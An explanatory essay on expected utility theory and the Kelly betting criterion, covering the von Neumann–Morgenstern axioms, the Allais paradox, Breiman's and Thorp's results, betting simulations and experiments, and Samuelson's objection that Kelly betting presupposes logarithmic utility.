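# Rational pursuit of goals without an expected-utility representation

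## What it takes for choices to be represented by expected utility

Expected utility theory is decision theory's standard account of how an agent should choose under risk. Each possible outcome gets a number, its utility, and each option gets the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the outcomes are. In this theory, a rational agent prefers the option with the higher average. Buchak's *Decision Theory* traces the idea to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 took the logarithm of a person's wealth as its utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in 1944. They worked out exactly which patterns of preference such an average can represent, and some sensible-looking ways of pursuing a goal are not among them.

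A gambler bets at even money on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Under the Kelly formula, a rule for making wealth grow as fast as possible over a long run of bets, she would stake 20% of her wealth on each toss. She finds the swings in her wealth too large, so she stakes half that amount, and she halves the Kelly stake on every other favourable bet too. Over the years she prospers. But Joseph Kadane showed in *Partial-Kelly Strategies and Expected Utility* (2011) that no single utility function makes a fixed fraction of the Kelly stake exactly optimal for every bet. Some function will fit her stake on any one bet, but a different bet will need a different function.

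Whether anything is wrong with her depends on what it takes for a utility function to fit her choices, and on why an agent should want one to fit.

### The axioms and the theorem

An agent prefers A to B when she finds A more choiceworthy, and she is indifferent when she finds them equally choiceworthy. Many economists use "prefers" to mean only that she would choose A over B. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so a surgical operation counts as one. The outcomes may themselves be lotteries. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, and the expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability.

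Von Neumann and Morgenstern put four conditions on an agent's preferences among all the lotteries that one can build from a given stock of outcomes:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
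- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them she prefers.

Continuity sounds wrong when A is death and C is ten dollars more than she has now. Many people insist that no chance of death, however small, is worth $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. To illustrate independence, Thoma's *Decision Theory* describes someone who would rather play for a 10% chance of a pitcher of beer than for a 20% chance of a pint. Learning that tonight's game may not take place should not change which game she hopes for.

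The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that she ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. So if her preferences violate even one axiom, no such function exists.

Suppose someone ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. By continuity, there is some chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, that she finds exactly as good as Bangkok for sure. If that chance is 3/4, we can give Amsterdam a utility of 0, Bangkok 3/4 and Cardiff 1. Now consider a coin flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam. By independence, she finds the flip equally good if Bangkok is replaced with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. The flip then gives her a 3/8 chance of Cardiff, and 3/8 is also its expected utility. Every lottery over the three cities reduces to some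 chance of Cardiff in this way, and she prefers a higher chance of Cardiff to a lower one, so she ranks the lotteries by expected utility. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), a computer-checked proof of the theorem, relies on the same three properties: preferences rise with the chance of the better prize, indifference carries over to mixtures, and continuity guarantees that the utility numbers exist.

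The choice of 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff was arbitrary. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 4, and every comparison between lotteries would come out the same. If u represents her preferences, then so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, since they differ only in zero point and in the size of a degree. It is therefore meaningless to say that Cardiff has twice the utility of some other city, but we can say that the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff, because that ratio is the same on every scale. The numbers also can't be used to compare the utility of one person's holiday with that of another's.

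The agent doesn't have to calculate expected utilities or even know about u, which the theorist constructs from the agent's preferences. Thoma stresses that the theorem shows only that one can represent the agent as maximizing expected utility, and that there may be other ways to represent her. The theorem applies if she obeys the axioms, but it doesn't require her to obey them.

Philosophers disagree about what the function measures. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak describes realists as taking utility to be something like strength of desire, which a person has whatever her preferences are. Constructivists take it to be only a summary of preferences that satisfy the axioms. This matters to the gambler because, as Buchak's handbook chapter explains, "maximize expected utility" can mean either "given your utility function, maximize its expectation" or "be such that there is some utility function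 whose expectation you maximize". A constructivist can't charge the gambler with failing at the first, since on his view she has no utility function. He has to say that her preferences should have been different, which requires an argument for the axioms.

### The Allais choices

Independence has drawn much of the criticism, most famously from the French economist Maurice Allais in 1953. He asked people to make two choices. The first is between $1 million for sure and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, where both gambles otherwise pay nothing.

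Most people take the sure million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second, for understandable reasons. In the first choice, taking the gamble means risking getting nothing when they could have been rich for certain. In the second, they will probably get nothing either way, so they may as well accept a slightly lower chance of winning for a bigger prize.

No utility function yields both answers. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Taking the sure million requires

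u(1) > 0.89 u(1) + 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

Taking the 10% chance of $5 million in the second choice requires

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) leaves

0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

The two results contradict each other. The proof holds whatever the three numbers are, so the contradiction remains even if the person is very cautious, or if the fifth million is worth much less to her than the first.

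To see where independence comes in, imagine that a draw from a hundred numbered tickets settles each lottery:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: sure million | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| First choice: gamble | $1m | $5m | $0 |
| Second choice: 11% of $1m | $0 | $1m | $1m |
| Second choice: 10% of $5m | $0 | $5m | $0 |

Within each choice, tickets 1–89 pay the same whichever option one picks, and independence requires ignoring what the options have in common. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical. People who answer in the usual way let tickets 1–89 affect their preferences, because they determine whether one option guarantees a million.

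Buchak thinks that expected utility theory fails to distinguish two reasons for caution. In her example, Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather have $50 guaranteed than risk ending up with nothing. Both choose $50 over a coin flip for $100, and the theory has to treat Bob as if he, like Alice, valued the second $50 less. This does no harm for a single choice, but over many choices it can imply preferences that Bob doesn't have, as it does in the Allais pair.

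### How a representation can be missing

The Allais chooser breaks independence. A person can also have preferences that go in a circle. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one, so we can't assign numbers to the three options that always give the one she prefers a higher number.

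Or she may leave options unranked. Thoma retells a case of Jean-Paul Sartre's, in which a young man can either stay and look after his mother, who is ill, or leave to fight with the French Resistance. He may think about it for a long time and still neither prefer one nor be indifferent. (On the economists' thin reading of preference this can't happen, since he will do one or the other.)

Continuity fails for anyone who gives one concern absolute priority over another. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) studies such rankings under the name "lexicographic". Suppose someone thinks no sum of money makes up for any added risk to a life. For them, gaining $10 is better than the status quo if it carries no risk of a death and worse if it carries any risk, however small, so no probability of death would make them indifferent.

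Choices can also change with the available options, because how someone values an option can depend on what they would be turning down. In an example of John Broome's, Maurice prefers sightseeing in Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, which bores him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home, because staying home would then be cowardly.

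The half-Kelly gambler's rule doesn't determine which of the four axioms she violates, because it only picks one of the stakes each bet allows and doesn't rank most other lotteries. Kadane's result implies that any complete list of preferences that agrees with her stakes must violate at least one of the four.

Many people's choices, like hers, don't fit expected utility. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports an experiment in which each subject made 75 choices. About 26% of subjects chose in line with a single ranking throughout, and 65% of those, or about one in six of all subjects, also fitted expected utility perfectly. Some of the rest were surely just careless, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people would stand by their departures from the theory on reflection.

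### Fixing what counts as an outcome

Describing outcomes in more detail easily removes these failures for almost anyone. If "one lump when I could have had two" and "one lump when I could have had three" count as different outcomes, the coffee drinker's preferences no longer form a cycle. The same method works for the Allais pair. Winning nothing after turning down a sure million may feel worse than winning nothing on a long shot, so the first can be treated as a separate outcome, "nothing, with regret", with its own utility. The proof above then fails, because the u(0) in the first inequality is no longer the same number as the u(0) in the second.

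*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) gives a systematic treatment of utility that depends on both what happened and what would have happened under another choice. Critics had objected that such preferences break the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and can be intransitive. The paper answers that violations can arise if outcomes include only what happened, but that the preferences satisfy all four axioms once outcomes also include what would have happened otherwise.

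Sometimes a finer description of an outcome is the correct one. Thoma discusses a lottery with a 99% chance of a trip to Venice, where the consolation prize is either a film about Venice or a boring evening at home. Someone who normally prefers the film to boredom may well choose boredom here, because the film would remind her of what she had missed. Her disappointment is part of the outcome, so a description that leaves it out is a bad one. The Allais case is harder because a person may care that the million is certain, rather than how she would feel afterwards, and certainty isn't a feature of any one outcome.

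Without some limit on how outcomes are distinguished, any set of choices can be represented as maximizing expected utility, because choices that share no outcomes cannot conflict. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that even an "agent" that does nothing trivially counts as a utility maximizer if inaction is given a utility of 1 and everything else 0.

Philosophers have proposed several limits on how finely outcomes may be distinguished. Broome would count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, and Gustafsson adopts a similar rule. James Dreier asks whether the agent actually has such a preference, and Philip Pettit whether the outcomes differ in some property she cares about. Buchak observes that Broome's rule brings a judgment about what one may reasonably care about into a theory that was supposed to leave ends to the agent. Fine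 distinctions also make completeness more demanding. If "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of the mountains" are separate outcomes, completeness requires Maurice to rank them against each other, even though he could never face that choice.

So the claim that no utility function fits someone's choices has content only once we specify what counts as an outcome. For the half-Kelly gambler, outcomes are amounts of wealth. If outcomes also included how she reached that wealth, such as "$1,100, reached by a half-Kelly stake", then a function that assigns 1 to every outcome reached by a half-Kelly stake and 0 to the rest would fit her choices perfectly, but it wouldn't explain why she bets as she does.

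### Serving a goal and being coherent

People use expected utility theory to spell out two ideas of rationality. Instrumental rationality is taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever the ends are. Coherence is agreement among one's preferences, of the kind the axioms describe. Buchak compares it to logical consistency among beliefs, which one can check without asking whether any particular belief is reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the representation theorems seem to turn the two ideas into a single demand, but that a puzzle remains because there are many ways to have consistent preferences, and perhaps not all of them amount to preferring the means to one's ends.

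Some requirements are closely linked to a person's ends, such as the requirement not to choose a stochastically dominated lottery. One lottery stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a higher chance for some level. Suppose a fair coin is tossed. Ticket X pays $20 on heads and $10 on tails, while ticket Y pays $10 on heads and $21 on tails. Both are certain to pay at least $10 and have an even chance of paying at least $20, but only Y can pay $21. Y therefore dominates X, even though X pays more if the coin lands heads. Someone who wants only money but takes X has chosen a worse means to her own end, and we can say so without mentioning a utility function.

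Every expected-utility maximizer who gives more money a higher utility respects stochastic dominance, but not everyone who respects stochastic dominance maximizes expected utility. In Allais's first choice, the sure million gives a better chance of at least $1 million (100% against 99%), while the gamble gives a better chance of $5 million. In the second choice, one option gives a better chance of at least $1 million (11% against 10%), while the other gives the only chance of $5 million (10%). Neither option dominates in either choice, so the usual answers don't violate stochastic dominance. If they are mistaken, it must be because they violate independence.

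Buchak thinks independence does not also follow from taking suitable means. Two people can value every sum of money alike and agree on all the probabilities, yet one may try to get as much money as she can by securing a moderate amount, while the other accepts a small chance of a great deal. On her view, how to trade a guarantee against a chance of something better is a further question about means, and expected utility theory has assumed a single correct answer to it. Broome argued for the opposite view in 1991. Thoma reports his suggestion that, if rationality is instrumental, all reasons for an act must derive from what it would be like to have done it in each of the states that might come about. What would have happened in some other state then gives no reason, and independence follows.

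The gambler's goal is a comfortable rate of growth without frightening losses, and she can state it, pursue it and do well or badly at it without having a utility function. If coherence is part of serving a goal well, her lack of a utility function is a sign that some of her choices serve her goal less well than they could. If coherence is a further requirement, she may be serving her goal as well as anyone can, and the theorist must give her a separate reason to be coherent. Money-pump arguments are the best-known attempt to establish the first view. They try to show that incoherent preferences lead an agent to pay for what she could have kept for free.

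## What the Kelly criterion maximizes

To judge whether the half-Kelly gambler serves her goal badly, we need to know what the full Kelly stake would have achieved. The Kelly criterion, or Kelly formula, picks the stake with the highest expected growth rate, meaning the average change per bet in the logarithm of wealth. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, derived it from the theory of noisy communication lines. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956) describes a gambler who gets early word of baseball results over an unreliable wire, can still bet on them at even money, and must decide how much to stake on each tip.

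### Deriving the stake

Suppose she wins each bet with probability p and always stakes the same fraction f of her current wealth. A win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. If she starts with V₀ and has W wins and L losses in n bets, she ends with

Vₙ = V₀ (1 + f)^W (1 − f)^L.

Taking logarithms and dividing by n gives her average growth per bet:

(1/n) log(Vₙ/V₀) = (W/n) log(1 + f) + (L/n) log(1 − f).

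By the law of large numbers, the share of wins approaches p as the bets go on, so her growth approaches

g(f) = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

This is also the expected change in the logarithm of her wealth on any one bet. At the maximum its derivative is zero, so p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which gives f = 2p − 1. The curve bends downward everywhere, so this is its only peak. If p is 1/2 or less, she does best not to bet. For a bet that pays b times the stake, the same steps give f = (bp − (1 − p))/b, which Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, abbreviate to "edge over odds". The edge is the numerator, the expected profit per dollar staked.

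For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the best stake is 20%. Growth is then 0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8, or about 0.020 per toss in natural logarithms, which is roughly 2% a toss. A typical run of 100 tosses has 60 heads, and it multiplies her wealth by 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5. Other stakes compare as follows, with wealth as a multiple of what she started with:

| Stake | Growth per toss | Wealth after 100 tosses with 60 heads | Mean wealth after 100 tosses |
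|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 0.020 | 7.5 | 50 |
| 30% | 0.015 | 4.4 | 339 |
| 40% | −0.002 | 0.8 | 2,200 |
| 50% | −0.034 | 0.03 | 13,800 |
| 100% | minus infinity | 0 | 83 million |

Growth turns negative at a stake of about 39%. At 40%, the expected three wins and two losses in five tosses multiply her wealth by 1.4³ × 0.6², or 0.988, a loss of about 1%. If she goes on betting for ever, her wealth almost surely (with probability one) grows without limit at stakes below this critical level, and almost surely shrinks towards zero at stakes above it, even though every bet is in her favour (Thorp 1971, *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*).

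Mean wealth rises with the fraction f that she stakes. Each toss multiplies the mean by 1 + 0.2f, so she maximizes it by staking everything, which makes it 1.2ⁿ times her starting wealth after n tosses. But she then has money left only if every toss lands heads, which has probability 0.6ⁿ. After ten tosses she has a 0.6% chance of holding 1,024 times her starting wealth, and otherwise she has nothing. Kelly thought a high mean would be "little comfort" to a gambler who was almost certainly broke.

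Results at the Kelly stake also vary widely around the typical one. *Optimal Betting* (Hakobyan and Lototsky, 2025) gives the variance of growth on one even-money bet as p(1 − p)[log(1 + f) − log(1 − f)]². For our coin and a 20% stake, the standard deviation is about 0.2 per toss, ten times the growth rate. Over 100 tosses, expected log growth and its standard deviation are both about 2. A gambler one standard deviation below average therefore ends roughly where she began, while one who is one standard deviation above average ends with about 55 times her starting wealth. The chance of being behind after 100 tosses is about 18%.

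### Getting ahead and staying ahead

Kelly wrote that a gambler who stakes the Kelly fraction will, with probability one, "eventually get ahead and stay ahead" of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (Busseti, Ryu and Boyd, 2016) gives a short proof. If one gambler stakes 20% on our coin and another stakes 10%, the logarithm of the ratio of the first gambler's wealth to the second's rises by 0.087 on heads and falls by 0.118 on tails, an average rise of about 0.005 a toss. This logarithm is a random walk with an upward drift, so it eventually goes to infinity.

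This leaves out rivals who vary their stakes, for instance by betting more after a loss, and Kelly acknowledged that he had proved nothing about them. Leo Breiman's 1961 paper *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* covers any rival who bets without foresight and never risks going broke, in any game with finitely many outcomes that can be repeated independently. The rival's shortfall on each bet is the amount by which his expected log growth is below the Kelly bettor's. If his shortfalls add up to infinity, the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the rival's almost surely tends to infinity. Later authors call such a rival's strategy "essentially different". If the shortfalls add up to a finite amount, the ratio converges to a finite value, and either bettor may end up ahead.

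Thorp warned that readers often overlook this qualification. Suppose a rival sits out the first toss and then stakes 20% of his wealth on each later one. His total shortfall in expected log wealth is 0.020. But there is a 40% chance that the first toss lands tails, and if it does, he stays 25% richer than the Kelly bettor.

Now suppose he sits out tosses 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. These get so rare that his long-run growth rate equals the Kelly bettor's, but his shortfalls add up to infinity, so by Breiman's theorem the Kelly bettor's lead eventually grows without limit. This happens slowly. He sits out only 20 of the first million tosses, after which the Kelly bettor has about a 60% chance of being ahead. Finkelstein and Whitley (1981), in *Optimal strategies for repeated games*, show that two fortunes can have the same long-run growth rate even though one stays at 1 and the other grows like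 e^√n. This is why Breiman compared wealth directly instead of growth rates.

The theorem is about the limit as the number of bets grows without bound. Thorp notes that in any real application the number is finite, and the Kelly bettor is ahead only with some probability below one. For our coin, someone who stakes 20% has about a 70% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes 10% after 100 tosses, and about a 94% chance after 1,000. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* presents theory and evidence that the wait before the Kelly bettor is likely to be ahead can be very long for risky ventures, and moderate when risk is low.

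### Reaching a target

Breiman's other main result concerns the number of bets needed to reach or pass a target, such as 100 times one's starting wealth. As the target moves further away, the Kelly bettor's expected number of bets becomes at least as low as anyone else's. In the limit, a rival's expected delay is his total shortfall divided by the Kelly growth rate. The man who sits out only the first toss is therefore one toss late, while someone who stakes 10% throughout falls ever further behind as the target increases. For a hundredfold gain, dividing log 100 by the growth rate gives about 229 tosses at the Kelly stake and about 306 at half that stake.

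The theorem requires that the possible changes in log wealth on a Kelly bet not all be whole multiples of one number, a technical condition that our coin meets. For nearer targets, Breiman proved only that no strategy beats the Kelly stake by more than a fixed number of bets, which is the same for every target and strategy. Other strategies can do better close to the goal. For example, a gambler with $99 who needs $100 only has to stake $1, while the Kelly stake is $19.80.

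Breiman conjectured that the fastest way to reach a fixed target was to bet the Kelly fraction while wealth was below some threshold and, above it, to stake just enough to reach the target with one win. Hayes (2011) disproved this fifty years later in *How Not to Win a Million Dollars*.

A gambler may instead need a certain sum by a deadline. If she has half of it and one toss left, staking everything gives her a 60% chance of reaching it, while the Kelly stake gives her none. Breiman worked out the strategy with the highest chance of reaching a given sum in a given number of tosses, and showed that the Kelly bettor's chance approaches that maximum as the number of tosses grows.

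### The median

Median final wealth is the level a bettor has an even chance of reaching. Ethier (2004), in *The Kelly system maximizes median fortune*, argues that maximizing this median is a desirable property of Kelly betting. He had proved only an asymptotic version in 1988, which he extended because readers might doubt that it applied to real betting.

Long (2026), in *Exact Finite-Horizon Quantile Kelly for Repeated Multi-Outcome Events*, shows how to find the exact stake that maximizes median wealth after a finite number of bets. For our coin, one divides the median number of heads in n tosses by n and uses the result as the probability of heads in Kelly's formula. In three tosses the median number of heads is two, so the best stake is 2 × 2/3 − 1, or one third. It gives a median of 1.19 times the starting wealth, against 1.15 for the Kelly stake. The best stake varies widely when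 n is small. It is everything for one toss, nothing for two, a third for three and nothing for four. At five tosses the median is three heads, exactly 60%, so the best stake is 20%. It is also 20% at every other multiple of five, including 100, and for other numbers of tosses it gets closer to 20% as n increases.

Long compares only gamblers who stake the same fraction every time, and this restriction matters a lot. Suppose there are again three tosses, and a gambler starts with $3 and stakes it all. If she wins, she stakes $2 of her $6. If she wins again, she stops at $8, and if she loses, she stakes her remaining $4. She reaches $8 with probability 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6), or 50.4%, so her median is 2.67 times her starting wealth. She goes broke the other 49.6% of the time. The median is a poor summary of this plan because it would be the same if the worse half of her results were only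 mild losses.

### Beating one opponent

If all that counts is who finishes ahead, and not by how much, the Kelly bettor can be more likely to lose than to win against a single opponent over a fixed number of bets. For example, if she stakes 20% on a single toss and her opponent stakes 21%, he finishes slightly ahead whenever the coin lands heads, which is 60% of the time.

In *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios*, Bell and Cover (1988) show that Kelly investing is optimal in a modified game between two investors. Before investing, each player may exchange their capital for a fair gamble, a random sum whose average is no more than that capital. A player who wants to finish with more than the opponent does best to take a sum drawn uniformly from between zero and twice their capital, then invest it by the Kelly criterion. No opponent then has more than a 50% chance of finishing ahead. The result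 holds for a single bet as well as for many, so it does not depend on long-run behavior. Kelly investing also remains optimal for every payoff that never falls as the ratio of the player's wealth to the opponent's rises, although the best opening gamble depends on the payoff.

The proof rests on an inequality that Finkelstein and Whitley had also established for any finite number of bets: the expected ratio of a rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's is at most 1. With our coin, a rival who stakes f on one toss has an expected ratio of

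0.6 × (1 + f)/1.2 + 0.4 × (1 − f)/0.8 = 1,

whatever f is. Now suppose the rival's result is r times what Kelly investment of her original capital would have given. After her opening gamble, her chance of finishing below him is at most r/2. Since r averages at most 1, his overall chance of winning is at most 1/2.

With this coin, even someone who stakes everything has an expected ratio of exactly 1, so the inequality doesn't by itself single out the Kelly stake. Finkelstein and Whitley therefore used the inverse ratio, the Kelly bettor's wealth divided by a rival's. Its expected value is always at least 1, and equals 1 only if the two make equivalent bets at every stage. Against someone who doesn't bet, it is 1.04 after one toss.

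### A simulation of 700 bets

William Ziemba and Donald Hausch ran a simulation in 1986 that gives a better feel for how much the results vary. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, reports it in detail. An investor starts with 1,000 and makes 700 bets. Each bet has an edge of 14%, but the odds range from even money, with a 57% chance of winning, to 5 to 1, with a 19% chance. The Kelly stakes run from 14% of wealth on the first kind down to 2.8% on the second. Ziemba and Hausch repeated the 700 bets 1,000 times:

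| Final wealth | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 18 | 145 |
| Median | 17,269 | 8,043 |
| Mean | 48,135 | 13,069 |
| Highest | 483,883 | 111,770 |
| Runs ending above 1,000 | 870 | 954 |
| Runs ending above 100,000 | 166 | 1 |

Full Kelly multiplied the investor's money by more than 100 in 16.6% of runs, compared with 0.1% for half Kelly. But full Kelly also failed to increase the investor's money in 13% of runs, compared with 4.6% for half Kelly, and in the worst run it lost 98% of the money. The worst result depends heavily on the number of runs, and Ziemba also reports a later simulation of the same bets in which the worst full-Kelly run ended at 4.

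Most of the 700 favourable bets are long shots that call for small stakes, so full Kelly gives an expected growth of only about 0.004 per bet, averaged over the five kinds of bet. All 700 together therefore add only about as much growth as 140 tosses of the 60% coin. At that rate, the median should be about 16,900, close to the simulation's.

### People betting on the 60% coin

In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2016) gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. Most were students of economics or finance, or young professionals at finance firms. Haghani and Dewey told them that heads would come up 60% of the time. Participants could bet any part of their balance on either side and would keep what they had at the end, up to $250. They learned of this cap only when a bet could take their balance to it.

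The average payout was $91. Only 21% of participants reached the cap (counting anyone who finished with at least $200), and 28% went broke, finishing with less than $2. In simulations, Haghani and Dewey found that staking a constant 10%, 15% or 20% of the balance would have reached the cap about 95% of the time. Participants' mean stake was 15%, so they did not bet too much on average, but their stakes were erratic. Eighteen of them bet everything on a single flip, and some raised their stakes after losses. Only five had heard of the Kelly criterion.

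Some of this was bad betting on almost any view of rationality. Forty-one participants bet on tails at least once, and 29 did so more than five times. If the coin is as described, a bet on heads stochastically dominates a bet of the same size on tails. A few participants may have doubted the 60% bias, although three quarters of those who answered a question about it afterwards said they believed in it. Those who bet on tails most often were more likely to do so just after a string of heads, which looks more like the gambler's fallacy than a test of the coin.

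It's harder to fault participants for departing from the 20% stake itself. Haghani and Dewey offer the Kelly criterion only as a useful heuristic for this game. The cap changes the best stake, and hardly anyone's whole wealth was $25, so a participant could reasonably take more risk with the $25 than with her savings. Going broke doesn't prove she made a mistake either, since someone who bets everything once on heads for fun will lose it 40% of the time. Because steady stakes of 10% and 20% were about equally likely to reach the cap, participants had almost no reason to prefer full Kelly to half Kelly in this game.

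## Whether Kelly betting needs a logarithmic utility function

Kelly betting brings fast growth, an eventual lead over rivals and early arrival at distant targets, and one can state all of this without mentioning utility. But staking for the highest expected growth rate is the same as maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. Many economists conclude that the rule suits only people whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. Their argument has two premises:

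- A betting rule is right for someone only if it maximizes her expected utility.
- The Kelly rule maximizes expected utility only for someone with a logarithmic utility function.

So the Kelly rule is right only for people with logarithmic utility. Paul Samuelson, the economist who pressed this argument hardest, was still making it in his 2004 essay *The backward art of investing money*. He wrote that only these people should maximize the geometric mean of their returns, as a Kelly bettor does.

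The premise about logarithms is hard to dispute. Thorp reports a theorem about utility functions that rise with wealth at an ever slower rate. Any two such functions require different stakes on at least one bet, unless they are the same up to a change of scale. So any such function other than the logarithm departs from Kelly on some bet. The two sides disagree instead about whether a betting rule has to maximize expected utility at all.

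### Samuelson's valid theorem and false corollary

Samuelson's objection goes back to a lunch he describes in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). He offered some colleagues a bet on a coin toss, his $200 against their $100. One of them refused a single bet but offered to take a hundred, because he would then be virtually sure to come out ahead. His chance of avoiding a loss over a hundred bets was indeed above 99%. Samuelson replied that someone who maximizes expected utility must also weigh the small chance of a very large loss.

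He then proved that if someone would refuse a bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way, he must refuse any sequence of such bets. He would refuse the last bet however the earlier ones had gone, which makes the one before it the last, and so on back to the start. (The colleague could still be consistent if he would accept a single bet once he was a little richer.)

Samuelson (1971), in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, applied the same reasoning to Kelly betting. He accepted the theorem that, in a long enough sequence, the Kelly bettor will almost certainly end with more wealth, and so more utility, than someone who follows a different rule. He called it a "false corollary" that her expected utility must also be higher.

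His counterexample is the family of power utilities, w^γ/γ, where γ is any number except zero. After n bets, wealth is the starting sum multiplied by n random factors X₁ to Xₙ. If the bets are independent, then

E[(X₁X₂…Xₙ)^γ] = E[X₁^γ] × E[X₂^γ] × … × E[Xₙ^γ].

The bettor therefore does best overall by choosing the best stake for each bet separately. That stake is the same whether she makes one bet or a million, and it differs from the Kelly stake.

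In letters that Ziemba discusses, Samuelson imagined three investors. They can hold cash, which earns nothing, or a stock that turns each dollar into either $4 or 25 cents, with equal chances. Harriet's utility is −1/w, Dick's is log w and Tom's is √w. Each of them rebalances every period to keep the same share of wealth in the stock. The last two columns of the table give the certain growth per period that the investor would find exactly as good as the risky plan:

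| Investor | Best share in stock | Growth per period in a typical run | Sure growth as good as own plan | Sure growth as good as Dick's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harriet | 2/9 | 18% | 11% | 0% |
| Dick | 1/2 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Tom | all | 0% | 56% | 41% |

After 100 periods, Dick has about a 96% chance of being richer than Harriet. Yet Harriet finds his plan no better than keeping all her money in cash, because her utility counts losses near zero wealth very heavily. About half of the expected value of 1/w under Dick's plan, where w is final wealth, comes from runs with 20 or fewer good periods in 100. Such a run has a probability of less than one in a billion, but it would leave her with less than a hundred-millionth of her starting wealth. Lengthening the game doesn't help, because runs this bad become rarer but also more ruinous, and the two effects cancel out.

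Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2025) show in *The Importance of Unlikely Events* that this is typical. Over a long horizon, an investor with power utility holds the portfolio that a Kelly investor would hold if good and bad periods came in different proportions than they actually do. Harriet's 2/9 is the Kelly share for a stock that does well a third of the time, and Tom's is the Kelly share for one that does well four-fifths of the time. For most other utility functions too, runs whose probability vanishes as the horizon grows determine the choice.

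Eden and colleagues don't say whether people ought to choose this way, and Samuelson's examples can make one doubt that they should. Tom's plan typically leaves him with no growth, yet he values it as highly as guaranteed growth of 56% a period, because of runs in which the stock does well about 80% of the time. The corollary is still false, but someone who hasn't already accepted expected utility may look at Tom and count the result against the theory.

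The corollary can fail even if utility has an upper limit, which keeps enormous gains from dominating. It fails for Harriet, whose utility has such a limit. Samuelson adds that if utility is also finite at zero wealth, no fixed fraction is optimal. The Kelly fraction may be the best fixed fraction, but many nearby fractions do equally well in the long run, and the optimal strategy is usually to bet more than Kelly when poor and less when rich.

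Samuelson opens *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979) by granting that the Kelly bettor will, with probability approaching one, "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk". He didn't mind, because he wasn't trying to end up richer than the Kelly bettor.

### Thorp's recipe

Thorp "heartily" agreed that the corollary was false. He had already published a counterexample, in which someone who wants the highest expected wealth has to stake everything on every favourable toss. He was puzzled that anyone had believed the corollary, since different utility functions obviously favour different strategies.

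His defence of Kelly doesn't use the corollary. He separates theories of utility that describe or predict what people do from prescriptive ones, and he calls a prescriptive theory "a recipe for optimally achieving a stated goal". The logarithm is his recipe for two goals: almost surely ending up with more wealth than any essentially different strategy would have produced, and reaching a distant sum in the shortest expected time. He cites Breiman's theorems as evidence that the recipe works. People with other goals should use a different recipe.

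Thorp thought that almost surely having more was a suitable goal for most institutional portfolio managers and for wealthy families who spend only a small part of what they have, but not for everyone. Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, had written that investors act absurdly if they maximize certain other utilities over a long horizon. Thorp called this position "unsubstantiated and unreasonable".

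So Thorp rejects the premise that a rule is right for someone only if it maximizes her expected utility. He asks only whether the rule attains the goal. Harriet therefore can't object that Kelly betting has a low expected utility for her, because Thorp never recommended it to her.

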